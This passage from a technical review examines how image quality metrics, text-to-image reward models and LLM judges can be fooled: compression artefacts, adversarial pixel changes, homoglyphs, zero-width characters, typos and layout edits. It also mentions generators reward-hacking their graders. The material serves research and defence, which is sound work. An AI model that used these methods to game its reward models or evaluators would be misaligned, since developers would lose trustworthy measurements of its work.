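JPEG compression had an even larger effect. Saving 256-pixel face photographs at quality 75, PIL's default, gave an FID of about 21 between the compressed and uncompressed versions. The FIDs of recent generators on these faces differed by less than 1. Parmar and colleagues call the compressed photographs perceptually indistinguishable from the originals, citing a high PSNR, but this is weak evidence given how PSNR handles the striped patterns.

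Compression can also improve a score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on church photographs from a dataset stored as JPEGs. Compressing the generator's output as JPEGs at quality 87 improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48, because the compressed images had more in common with the training files. This 13% improvement in FID doesn't mean that discarding information made the pictures better.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators and found that repeating the same training with different random seeds typically changes FID by 1–2%. They recommend treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. The gain from compression is ten times that margin, though the comparison is rough because their generators were of a different kind.

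#### What was standardised

Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a program that resizes with PIL's bicubic filter and includes precomputed statistics for common datasets. They also recommended storing new training images as lossless PNG files. Not all researchers have switched to clean-fid. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) uses the older PyTorch program and bilinear resizing to stay comparable with most published scores. *Preserve to Compress* (2026), which presents an image compression method, uses the default resizing of another library, TorchMetrics. Both enlarge small images to 299 pixels, so they avoid the aliasing that shrinking causes, but their scores still shouldn't be compared with clean-fid scores.

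A shared procedure makes FID scores comparable, but FID is still not invariant to compression. If one developer compresses images as JPEGs and another doesn't, the difference still affects their clean-fid scores.

### Too sensitive to faint changes, or blind to visible ones

A metric is too sensitive near the threshold if a change that people can barely detect moves its score as much as damage they clearly see. It is not sensitive enough to visible damage if its score hardly moves when people see the picture getting worse. Many metrics have both faults, for different kinds of error. The University of Cambridge report shows an image distorted in five ways, all with the same PSNR. The change in brightness is almost unnoticeable, while the added wave pattern is the most noticeable of the five.

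Researchers usually validate a metric by correlating its scores with human opinion scores, but a metric can correlate highly and still overreact to invisible changes and underreact to visible ones. Distortion can be measured in just-noticeable differences (JNDs). When two images are one JND apart, people pick the more distorted one 75% of the time. Suppose a metric returns 80, 90 and 91 for distortions of 0.1, 0.2 and 3 JND. Its score rises by 10 for a change almost nobody can see and by only 1 for visible damage, but its rank correlation is a perfect 1 because the order is right. Linear correlation can miss the problem too, since researchers often fit a curve to the metric's scores before calculating it.

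Pooling mild and severe distortions also inflates the correlation. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, tested metrics on 300 compressed images with distortions from 0 to 3.8 JND. To measure such small differences, the dataset's creators had viewers compare images both in a plain display and in a flickering one that enlarged the picture and doubled the errors. The table gives rank correlations for all 300 images, for the 115 with distortions of up to one JND, and for the 185 above that.

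| Metric | All images | Up to 1 JND | Above 1 JND |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPIQ | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| DISTS | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| LPIPS | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| SSIM | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

TOPIQ, a learned metric, has a respectable overall correlation but cannot rank the faint distortions. Nearly half of all possible pairs combine a faint distortion with a visible one, and those pairs are easy to order. Mohammadi and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Their values imply that TOPIQ correctly orders about 90% of the mixed pairs, 74% of the pairs with two visible distortions, and 50% of the pairs with two faint ones, which is no better than chance. PSNR does worse on visible distortions, where its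 correlation is half what it is on faint ones.

The low correlation doesn't show whether TOPIQ is too sensitive to faint distortions or not sensitive enough, since either could produce a wrong ranking. The dataset also has only five source photographs. The results differ from those for the striped patterns, where SSIM did very badly on contrast sensitivity. Here it is among the better metrics for faint distortions. Compression errors tend to grow at many widths at once, so a metric can rank them well even if it weights the widths wrongly.

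Opinion scores are a poor standard for faint distortions, and a metric trained on them learns little about differences near the threshold of visibility. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?*, Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026) had 20 people rate compressed videos on a scale where 5 means "imperceptible" and 4 "perceptible but not annoying". At the compression level where a quarter of viewers notice a difference, the average rating was 4.79. The ratings differed significantly from those of the reference, a nearly lossless copy, for only 11% of the videos.

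Widely used test sets contain few faint distortions. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, estimate that the mildest distortions in TID2013 are typically about 1.6 JND from the original, and that its levels are about 2 JND apart. This makes the conversion behind the rotation thresholds described earlier less reliable, because Alabau-Bosque and colleagues fitted it to TID2013 and would have had few distortions near the threshold.

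Jenadeleh and colleagues' new dataset has 9,618 compressed images in steps of about 0.2 JND, which they set using ColorVideoVDP. They found that the 36 metrics they ran on it disagreed more as the steps got smaller, particularly about the output of learned compression methods. One of these methods, trained to tolerate small movements of texture, shifts fine details slightly, and metrics that compare images position by position tend to penalise such shifts. The dataset can't yet show which metrics are right because it has no human ratings.

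## Searching for the invisible change that moves the score most

The changes discussed so far, such as shifts and JPEG compression, happen in ordinary use. A deliberate search can find much worse ones. Given an image and a grader, it looks for the change that moves the score most while viewers still see no difference. The method comes from research on object classifiers, where images altered this way are called adversarial examples.

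This search matters even if nobody wants to cheat, because the reward hacking described earlier can exploit the same weaknesses. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted a photograph only to raise its score, with no limit on how visible the changes could be, all four graders they tried gave higher scores to versions with annoying distortions.

### Why random changes understate the problem

An image grader takes in many thousands of numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can add up. Suppose a grader scores pictures of 224 × 224 pixels from 0 to 100. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so each picture has 150,528 values. The grader's gradient lists how fast the score rises or falls as each value increases. If these rates average 0.01 in absolute size, changing one value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the score by about 0.00004 points.

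Someone who knows the gradient can raise every value with a positive rate and lower every value with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and the total is

150,528 × (1/255) × 0.01 ≈ 5.9 points.

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in score is approximately ε times the sum of the absolute rates at which the score changes with each value. The rule is approximate because these rates change as the picture does.

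If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel. With rates of equal size, the typical change in score is about 0.015 points, nearly 400 times smaller, because the sum of random contributions typically grows only with the square root of their number. Thousands of tests with random noise would not reveal that a 5.9-point change is possible.

Real graders show a similar gap. In a preliminary experiment in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that random noise moved quality scores by only 2.09 points out of 100 on average, although it changed an object classifier's answer for 92.6% of images. A directed search then lowered the rank correlation between human ratings and the scores of DBCNN, a no-reference metric, by 0.64. The search used only the scores, so keeping a grader's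 internals secret isn't much protection. However, Yang and colleagues used a mathematical model of visibility to keep the changes hidden, which is weaker evidence that people can't see them than asking viewers would be.

Tests of a quality grader also need a stricter limit on the change than tests of an object classifier. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 leave a photograph's contents clear but cover it in visible noise. A classifier that then names a different object is wrong, but a quality grader should lower its score because the picture looks worse.

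### Letting viewers decide what is invisible

Zhang and colleagues therefore combined an automatic search with human screening. For an original image x₀ and a grader G, their program looked for an altered image x that maximised

−D(x, x₀) + λ(G(x) − q₀)²,

where D is the distance given by a full-reference metric and q₀ is the original's mean opinion score. The first part favours images close to the original, and the second favours scores far from the human rating. Raising λ gives the second part more weight, which usually produces a larger error and a more visible change.

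A simpler design would fix a maximum distance and search within it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this partly because such a search tends to go to the maximum, even when a smaller change would move the score nearly as much. Their version always gives some credit for making the change less visible.

They tested four no-reference metrics built on different principles. BRISQUE uses hand-chosen statistics of natural photographs, and CORNIA compares patches of the image with a learned collection of typical patches. Ma19 is a four-layer neural network trained on pairs of damaged images without human ratings. UNIQUE is a much larger network trained on six sets of human-rated images. They set D in turn to the largest change to any single colour value, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS.

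The starting images were 12 photographs with compression, blur or noise. For each combination of photograph, grader and distance measure, the program produced 32 altered versions with different values of λ, or 6,144 in all. Fifteen people compared the versions with the originals, sitting at a distance of twice the screen's height and seeing each image for one second, with half a second of grey between the two. For each combination, the researchers kept the version that moved the score most while passing the earlier 75% identical-or-not rule. This left 192 counterexamples, and nearly all the changes to their colour values were smaller than 4 levels out of 255.

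Before the search, the graders' rank correlations with human opinion ranged from 0.90 to 0.97. The table gives the correlations for each distance measure across the 12 original images and their 12 counterexamples.

| Grader | Largest colour change | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| CORNIA | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Ma19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
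| UNIQUE | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

All four graders failed, whichever measure the search used. The near-zero correlations understate the failure, because half of the images in each calculation are the originals, which the graders ranked well. The graders must have ranked the counterexamples in nearly reverse order to bring the correlations that low. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that it was easier to raise the scores of poor images and lower those of good ones.

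Zhang and colleagues also compared each change in score with the largest change the grader's scale allowed, and averaged the logarithm of the ratio. If the logarithm is natural, UNIQUE's scores typically moved 81–91% of the way to the far end of the scale, and the other graders' scores moved 40–80% of the way. They suggest that UNIQUE's many parameters let it overfit its training images. That is plausible, but the four graders differ in too many respects for this comparison to establish it.

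Counterexamples that fooled one grader mostly had much less effect on the others. When the researchers tried each grader's counterexamples on the other three, the rank correlation stayed at 0.80 or above in 43 of 48 cases, and the lowest value was 0.61. The changes also appeared in different parts of the picture. Those for CORNIA followed edges and strong textures, while those for Ma19 formed blocks, which the researchers traced to the way its network pools information over regions. Comparing several graders could therefore expose a change that fools one of them, but it would protect less well against a search that targeted all of them at once.

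With only 15 observers in the human screening, some slightly visible versions will pass by luck, and choosing the largest score change among those that pass favours these borderline cases. A second group of viewers, shown only the 192 selected images, would have given a fairer estimate of how many were invisible. Still, only a large screening error could explain scores that moved across most of the scale.

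### Two related methods from vision science

Maximum differentiation compares two graders by using each to find the other's mistakes. Among images that the first grader scores equally, a program finds the ones that the second scores highest and lowest. For example, the first might give both images 60, while the second gives them 20 and 90. If people see no difference in quality, the second grader is wrong, and if one image looks much worse, the first is wrong. The program then swaps the graders' roles, as *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* explains. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* contrasts this single visual comparison with the thousands of ratings that an ordinary comparison of models needs. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' search, maximum differentiation can also expose a grader that misses visible damage, because the two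 images don't have to look alike.

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) uses a model to predict which distortions people will notice most and least. It computes the distortions that change the model's internal responses most and least for a given amount of pixel change. If J is the matrix of rates at which the responses change with the pixels, these distortions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The predicted detection threshold is proportional to 1/√v, where v is the eigenvalue, so if the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, people should need ten times as much of the second distortion to notice it. For a grader that outputs one number, the model predicts that the gradient is the most noticeable distortion and that any distortion at right angles to it is invisible. Zhang and colleagues describe their search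 as the reverse problem, because it starts from changes that people can't see and finds how far they move the score.

Berardino and colleagues trained three models on the same human ratings. On new images, the correlations with the ratings were 0.86 for a four-layer network with 436,908 parameters, 0.84 for a version of VGG, and 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of early human vision. They then took the distortions that each model predicted would be most and least noticeable, and measured how strong these had to be for 19 people to see them in six photographs. The 12-parameter model predicted human sensitivity far better than the two networks, although it had the lowest correlation with the ratings. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that this method can't separate models that agree on the two extremes but differ elsewhere.

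### Text-to-image reward models and later tests

A text-to-image reward model scores a generated picture together with its prompt. Developers use these models to train image generators, which creates a risk of reward hacking. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator can exploit brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt. People can see those changes, but the cause of the failure is similar to when a grader reacts to invisible ones.

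*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million pairs of human votes. As a precaution, its developers added random noise and random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation to the pictures. This probably makes the model steadier, but random noise is a much milder test than a directed search. The colour changes could also teach the model to ignore differences that voters cared about. The developers also added a separate penalty for reward hacking that they had already observed. Direct tests of such reward models against optimised invisible changes are hard to find, so it isn't clear how well any of them would resist one.

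The evidence is better for older kinds of grader. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) lists LPIPS and DreamSim among the metrics that adversarial changes can fool. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, fooled all four no-reference metrics they tested, using only the metrics' output scores. The altered images again did not transfer between metrics. In two of their examples, one score fell from 8.52 to 0.25 and another rose from 3.44 to 9.72. They relied on a limit on colour changes to preserve quality, so we can be less sure than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment that viewers would rate the altered images the same as the originals.

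Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, compared 15 metrics and found some highly resistant to the attacks they used. But resistance to one search is weak evidence of resistance to another. Liu and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' search on a metric called MANIQA, and the ranking of images did not change. A different search, which takes a single step along the gradient, cut MANIQA's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.88 to 0.42.

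### Steadier graders and what they cost

The first-order estimate suggests that making the rates smaller would help. Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that grows with the sum of the absolute rates. Calculating how each parameter affects this sum would be slow, so they estimated the sum by moving each training image slightly along its gradient and measuring how much the score changed. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings, with and without the penalty, for unaltered images and for images altered by the single-step search.

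| Grader | Unaltered, no penalty | Unaltered, with penalty | Altered, no penalty | Altered, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| DBCNN | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.32 | 0.20 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.83 | 0.82 | −0.38 | −0.35 |
| MANIQA | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.77 |

The penalty largely protected HyperIQA and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.04, but it hardly helped LinearityIQA. A heavier penalty generally gave more protection and less accuracy. A grader could reduce its rates just by compressing its scores into a narrower range. Compression leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so rank correlations rule it out as the explanation for HyperIQA's improvement.

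Liu and colleagues assumed that the altered images kept their human ratings, and set the attack strength so that most images had an SSIM above 0.9. SSIM performs poorly on faint stripes, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. If some changes were visible, part of the change in scores was justified.

#### Adversarial training

Another remedy is to search during training for changes that mislead the grader and teach it to resist them. An altered image keeps its original label in object classification, but its true quality rating may fall slightly if the change is faintly visible. Training a quality grader to return exactly the original score could therefore teach it to ignore real damage.

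Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, deal with this by using unaltered images as anchors. Suppose two unaltered images have human ratings of 5.0 and 5.5, and the program alters a third image rated 5.2. Training penalises the grader only if the altered image's score falls outside the range between the scores of the two anchors, which leaves some room for a real loss of quality. They also derive a bound on the largest error in a group of training images,

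E ≤ a + b + Rc,

where a is the largest error on the anchors, b is the largest gap in human rating between an image and its nearest anchors, R is the range of ratings and c is the largest remaining ranking penalty. With a = 0.1, b = 0.25, R = 10 and c = 0.01, no error in the group can exceed 0.45 points. The bound applies to images for which those quantities are known, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a new image.

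Gushchin and colleagues tested their full-reference metric on four searches not used in its training. Adversarial training raised the metric's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84. The improvement over earlier defences was at most 0.05, which suggests that most of the gain came from adversarial training in general. Its main drawback is the extra computation needed to search for new altered images throughout training.

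The 2025 work on CLIP, a network that links pictures with text, moves this burden to an earlier stage by building metrics on versions of CLIP that have already been adversarially trained as object classifiers.

#### Smoothing with a guaranteed bound

With either remedy, a better search might still find a change that moves the score. Certified methods guarantee that the score stays within a computed range under any change up to a stated size. One such method restricts the network's design so that its output never changes by more than its input does, but Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, note that such restrictions often reduce accuracy.

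Randomised smoothing works with an existing grader. It scores many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and reports the average or median score. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) uses the median because a few extreme scores affect it less. The length r of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of length r can't move the median below the score at percentile Φ(−r/σ) of the noisy copies or above the score at percentile Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. When r is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the scores there are 61 and 64, no change of that length can move the median outside 61 to 64.

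The guarantee covers only very small changes unless the noise is very large. In the invented example, changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 is a change of length √150,528/255, or about 1.52. Noise with σ = 0.1, which is plainly visible as grain, keeps the score between the 31st and 69th percentiles only for changes of length up to 0.05. Spread over the whole picture, a change of that length alters each value by about a thirtieth of the smallest step in an image file. To give the same guarantee against the 5.9-point change, σ would have to be about 3, although the entire range from black to white is 1.

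Shumitskaya and colleagues point out that noise can also hide the faint compression errors that a quality grader is supposed to detect. They therefore leave the image clean and add the noise to the network's features, the numbers it computes from the image. The slow part of the network then runs only once per image, and a small scoring module processes the 2,000 noisy copies of the features. Compared with earlier certified methods, this improved correlation with human ratings by up to 30.9% and reduced running time by 20.6% with the certificate, or 99.5% without it.

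The method gives a weaker guarantee because it treats the network as linear around each image when it converts a limit on feature changes into a limit on pixel changes. Real networks are only approximately linear there, so the resulting limit is an estimate, and a change within it could still move the score too far. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) is part of ongoing research on stricter bounds for models that output a number. Even an exact bound would measure the change in pixel values rather than how visible it is. A change of the same size can be invisible as fine grain across a whole picture but obvious as a mark on a face.

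### Small changes that sway people too

Much of this research assumes that people are unaffected by changes of a few levels out of 255. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this with changes designed to mislead object classifiers. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit. The researchers had pushed one copy towards one object class, such as cat, and the other towards another, such as truck. Participants had to choose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck, even when the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette.

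With changes of only 2 levels, people picked the copy that the researchers had pushed towards the named class in 52% of trials, reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network not used to design the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. People chose differently from the same pairs depending on the question, so they weren't simply picking the cleaner picture.

Earlier results were mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate the labels that machines gave to strange artificial pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement, which fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for superficial cues such as colour and for which answers people could choose from. Both used images that didn't look like normal photographs, so neither shows how people respond to subtle changes. Veerabadran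 and colleagues' design tests this better, but they found only a small effect.

Their experiment doesn't show that people were influenced by something they couldn't see. The researchers acknowledge that a limit on pixel changes doesn't stop people from detecting them, and some participants may have noticed differences between the copies. But a rate of 52% is compatible with changes far below the usual 75% detection threshold. "Imperceptible" is therefore too strong a word for a change that has only been shown to stay within a pixel limit, and a change that people fail to detect in a test could still affect their choices.

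This result does little to justify the graders' large score changes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52% preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.08 units. If invisible changes affect quality ratings to a similar degree, which this experiment did not test, people would barely react to changes that move a grader's score across most of its scale. Such a small human effect would be hard to rule out, however. Even an 80% chance of detecting a 52% preference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 4,900 independent choices.

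## LLM judges when the answer's characters, spelling or layout change

An invisible change to a photograph has to be faint, but an invisible edit to a text can replace one character with a completely different one, because readers see the characters' shapes while a language model receives numbers that encode them. Typos and stray blank lines are visible, but they also change those numbers, and both are common in the texts that LLM judges grade.

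### From letters to vectors

Unicode, the standard that covers most of the world's writing systems, gives every character a number called a code point. UTF-8, the usual way of storing code points, uses one to four bytes for each. A program turns the stored bytes back into code points and characters, and a font then draws each character as a visible shape, or glyph (Di Cristofaro, 2025, *Data interference*). Homoglyphs are characters whose glyphs are the same or nearly the same. For example, the Latin letter "o" (U+006F) takes one byte, while the Cyrillic letter that looks like it (U+043E) takes two.

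Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and passes the model a number for each one, so the model never receives the shapes of the characters. In an example from *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024), "Hello World" becomes tokens 15496 and 2159, and the second token includes the space before "World". The model uses each number to look up a vector, a list of values learned in training, and all its later calculations start from these vectors.

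The table shows how four small edits could change the tokens. The exact splits differ between tokenizers.

| Edit | What a reader sees | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hello World | "Hello", " World" |
| Cyrillic look-alike for the first "o" | Hello World | "Hell", Cyrillic "o", " World" |
| Zero-width space after "Hel" | Hello World | "Hel", one or more tokens for the invisible space, "lo", " World" |
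| Second space between the words | Hello&nbsp;&nbsp;World | "Hello", " ", " World" |
| Missing "l" | Helo World | "Hel", "o", " World" |

The first two edits leave the displayed text the same but remove the token for "Hello". *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates harmless text edits, includes doubled spaces because they shift token positions without changing the meaning.

Language models have seen many misspellings in training and can often work out the intended word from context, but they may still respond differently to a misspelt prompt. *Latent Undertow* (2026) compared models' responses to prompts with and without typos, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess 594 pairs. The models understood the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs but gave equivalent responses in only 76.6%. For example, one model answered a misspelt question about the capital of France correctly, but first remarked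 on the spelling.

### Which characters are invisible

Whether a character is invisible depends on the software that displays it. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, looked for invisible characters to hide in documents, so that writers could later tell whether a model was trained on those documents. They displayed 235 of Unicode's control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. They kept the 130 that had no visible effect, but warned that some of these might appear as symbols or gaps in other programs. A claim that a text edit is imperceptible should therefore say which software displayed the text, just as a claim about an image should give the viewing distance.

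Invisible characters can add many tokens to a model's input. In GPT-4's tokenizer, 106 of the 130 characters added three tokens each, so putting one of those 106 after every word of a 100-word answer would add about 300 tokens.

Whether these tokens reach a judge depends on how the text gets there. All 130 characters remained when the text was posted on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, but at most 20 remained in a PDF. When Li and colleagues asked chatbots to repeat a text exactly, DeepSeek returned all 130 characters and ChatGPT 32.

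The effect also depends on the language. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares models with different tokenizers, found that look-alike letters in English lowered accuracy by an average of 0.11, relative to accuracy on ordinary text. Zero-width characters made almost no difference in Chinese, but in Farsi they lowered accuracy by 0.24. Farsi spelling uses zero-width characters to control how letters join, so putting one in the wrong place is closer to a spelling mistake. These figures are for models answering questions, and a judge's verdicts could be more or less sensitive.

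### Yes-or-no verdicts on altered code

Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested a task closer to grading. They gave OpenAI models 300 JavaScript programs with correct descriptions and asked whether each program matched its description. The models answered "Yes" every time.

When the researchers then swapped a fifth of the programs' replaceable characters for look-alikes, the later of two GPT-3.5 versions still answered "Yes" for 84% of programs. When they put invisible characters after a fifth of all characters, it answered "Yes" for 66%. GPT-4o answered "Yes" for only about 1% in both cases.

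Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o noticed the strange characters and answered "No" as a precaution, but their experiment doesn't show whether it was being cautious or misread the input. "No" may also have been correct, because a JavaScript program won't run if one letter of the keyword "function" is Cyrillic. Look-alike letters are harmless in an essay, but in code they can be faults that a human reviewer would miss. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges.

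### Typos, slang and verdicts of bias

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the everyday noise of online writing. The study started with 42 questions that invite a stereotype. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. Combining each question with 91 pairs of names gave 3,822 items, and a Llama model wrote an answer to each. Four LLM judges then decided whether each answer supported the first person, the second or neither. The study counts a verdict for either person as a finding of bias, without checking whether it matched the stereotype.

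A program added five kinds of noise to the answers:

- Typo noise mistypes, swaps or deletes letters.
- Informal noise writes "u" for "you", stretches vowels and adds endings such as "lol".
- Colloquial noise is the same except that its endings come from Singaporean, Indian and West African English.
- Punctuation noise removes punctuation marks and often capital letters.
- Combined noise applies the informal, typo and punctuation rules in turn.

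Each kind of noise had five intensities, from a 10% to a 100% chance of altering each word or punctuation mark. The table gives results for typos and combined noise at 30%, which the researchers regard as closest to real user text. Flips between the two people count only in the flip rate column.

| Judge | Flip rate, typos | Neutral to biased, typos | Biased to neutral, typos | Flip rate, combined | Neutral to biased, combined | Biased to neutral, combined |
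|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 | 1.8% | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 | 2.1% | 28 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 | 6.3% | 178 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 | 12.3% | 288 | 0 |

Combined noise raised the share of answers that Llama judged biased from about 45% to 52%. The shift was spread across the questions, with flips towards bias outnumbering flips away from it for 41 of the 42 questions and equalling them for the other. A developer who used this judge to compare two chatbots could conclude that the one with sloppier spelling was more biased. For GPT-5.4, combined noise lowered the share by about 0.3 percentage points. Across all four judges combined, flips towards bias outnumbered flips away from it in all 25 conditions, but most of these flips came from the two weaker judges.

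GPT-5.4 flipped about 2% of its verdicts, about equally in both directions. These flips may just be random variation between runs, which Ryu and colleagues couldn't measure because they ran the judge on the clean text only once. Such variation matters less for the other three judges, which always chose their most probable token.

#### Why the flips go towards bias

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole answer to reach a neutral verdict, but can reach a verdict for one person from a fragment, such as a name that is still readable. Llama may also simply fall back on its preference for the second person listed when the text is hard to read. Of its 288 flips from neutral to biased under combined noise, 258 went to the second person, whom it already chose twice as often as the first on clean text.

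A third possibility is that the noise changed what the answers said. The rules leave content words in place and in order, but the researchers didn't recheck the altered answers' labels or ask people to read the answers. In their example of combined noise at full intensity, "know" becomes "now". A neutral answer may also depend on a few words, such as "don't have any information", and damage to those words would push verdicts towards bias. At the 30% setting, combined noise alters 47% of words, nearly twice the proportion of non-standard spellings the researchers cite for real text messages.

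Given the same altered answers, Gemma changed only 1.2% of its verdicts under typos and 1.8% under combined noise, which is good reason to think that most of the meaning survived. Llama's much higher flip rate therefore looks like a weakness in Llama as a judge, although we would need human ratings to know how many of its flips were mistakes.

### Layout, paraphrase and length

Dev and colleagues used the consistency tests in their Judge Reliability Harness to study changes that don't affect spelling. Three tests altered only the layout, by adding or removing blank lines, inserting clusters of spaces, or indenting lines. The researchers also sent identical copies to the judges, which were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

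The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged across the four judges. The judges mostly give yes-or-no verdicts on harmful content in FORTRESS and HarmBench, while in PERSUADE they mark school essays from 1 to 6.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (lowest and highest of three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
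| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes generally disrupt judges more than wording changes do. They also suggest that typos are likely to disrupt judges, although none of these tests included typos.

The results for identical copies weaken the conclusion about formatting on PERSUADE. The judges gave the expected mark to only 37.5% of unaltered essays, so a score of 35% after a layout change is little evidence that layout affects their marks. Layout changes also didn't consistently increase the average error, which was 0.8 marks for identical copies, 1.3 in one layout test, and 0.5 and 0.7 in the other two.

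Part of the problem is that the harness compares each verdict with an expected label, not with the judge's verdict on the original. Suppose the expected mark for an essay is 4, and a judge gives it a 3 both with and without added blank lines. The harness records a failure even though the mark did not change. The flip rate avoids this by comparing the judge's verdicts before and after the edit.

HarmBench provides the best evidence of a layout effect, since all three layout scores are 7 to 18 points below the score for identical copies. But the researchers selected only ten original items per benchmark, and the judges' scores on the identical copies ranged from 38% to 85%, so the averages are uncertain. On FORTRESS, layout made little difference, while paraphrasing lowered the score by 26 points.

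More worryingly, the judges matched the expected label on FORTRESS in only 50% of cases when a rewrite was supposed to turn a compliant response into a violation or the reverse, compared with 83% when nothing had changed. A judge that mostly repeats its first verdict would produce this pattern.

However, some of the rewrites may have been faulty. GPT-4o mini wrote them, and a reviewer accepted them all without edits. In the AI-agent records described earlier, where a different model inserted the violations, reviewers had to correct 14 of 16.

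### Damage that goes unpunished

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests only whether judges detect real damage. The program takes a good reference answer, damages a copy and has the judge pick the better of the two. The reference should always win, so the test needs no human labels. The program damages the copy by cutting the last sentences, shuffling sentences, altering numbers, deleting names or adding repeated sentences. Repeated sentences make the copy longer but worse, so they test whether the judge rewards length.

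KC tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as a judge on ten reference answers in each of four languages. KC applied each type of damage at two strengths and gave the judge each pair in both orders.

| Language | Preferred the reference, all damage | Preferred the padded copy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 17.5% |

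Excluding ties, the judge preferred the damaged answer in nearly a fifth of the English comparisons and a third of the Swahili ones. The padding figures come from 40 verdicts per language, so the English and Hindi figures represent 3 and 10 verdicts. KC doesn't report results for altered numbers separately, so we can't tell how often the judge missed a wrong number.

Some of the damage may also have been slight or absent. The rules for altering numbers and deleting names can change little in an answer that has neither, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters to help a program find names. The paper's formula for padding adds only one repeated sentence at either strength. Results from one small judge are also weak evidence about the models that developers now use for important grading.

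### Cleaning the text before grading

The simplest remedy for invisible edits is to remove them before the judge reads the answer. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does this by removing or standardising invisible characters and then replacing suspicious look-alikes with ordinary letters.

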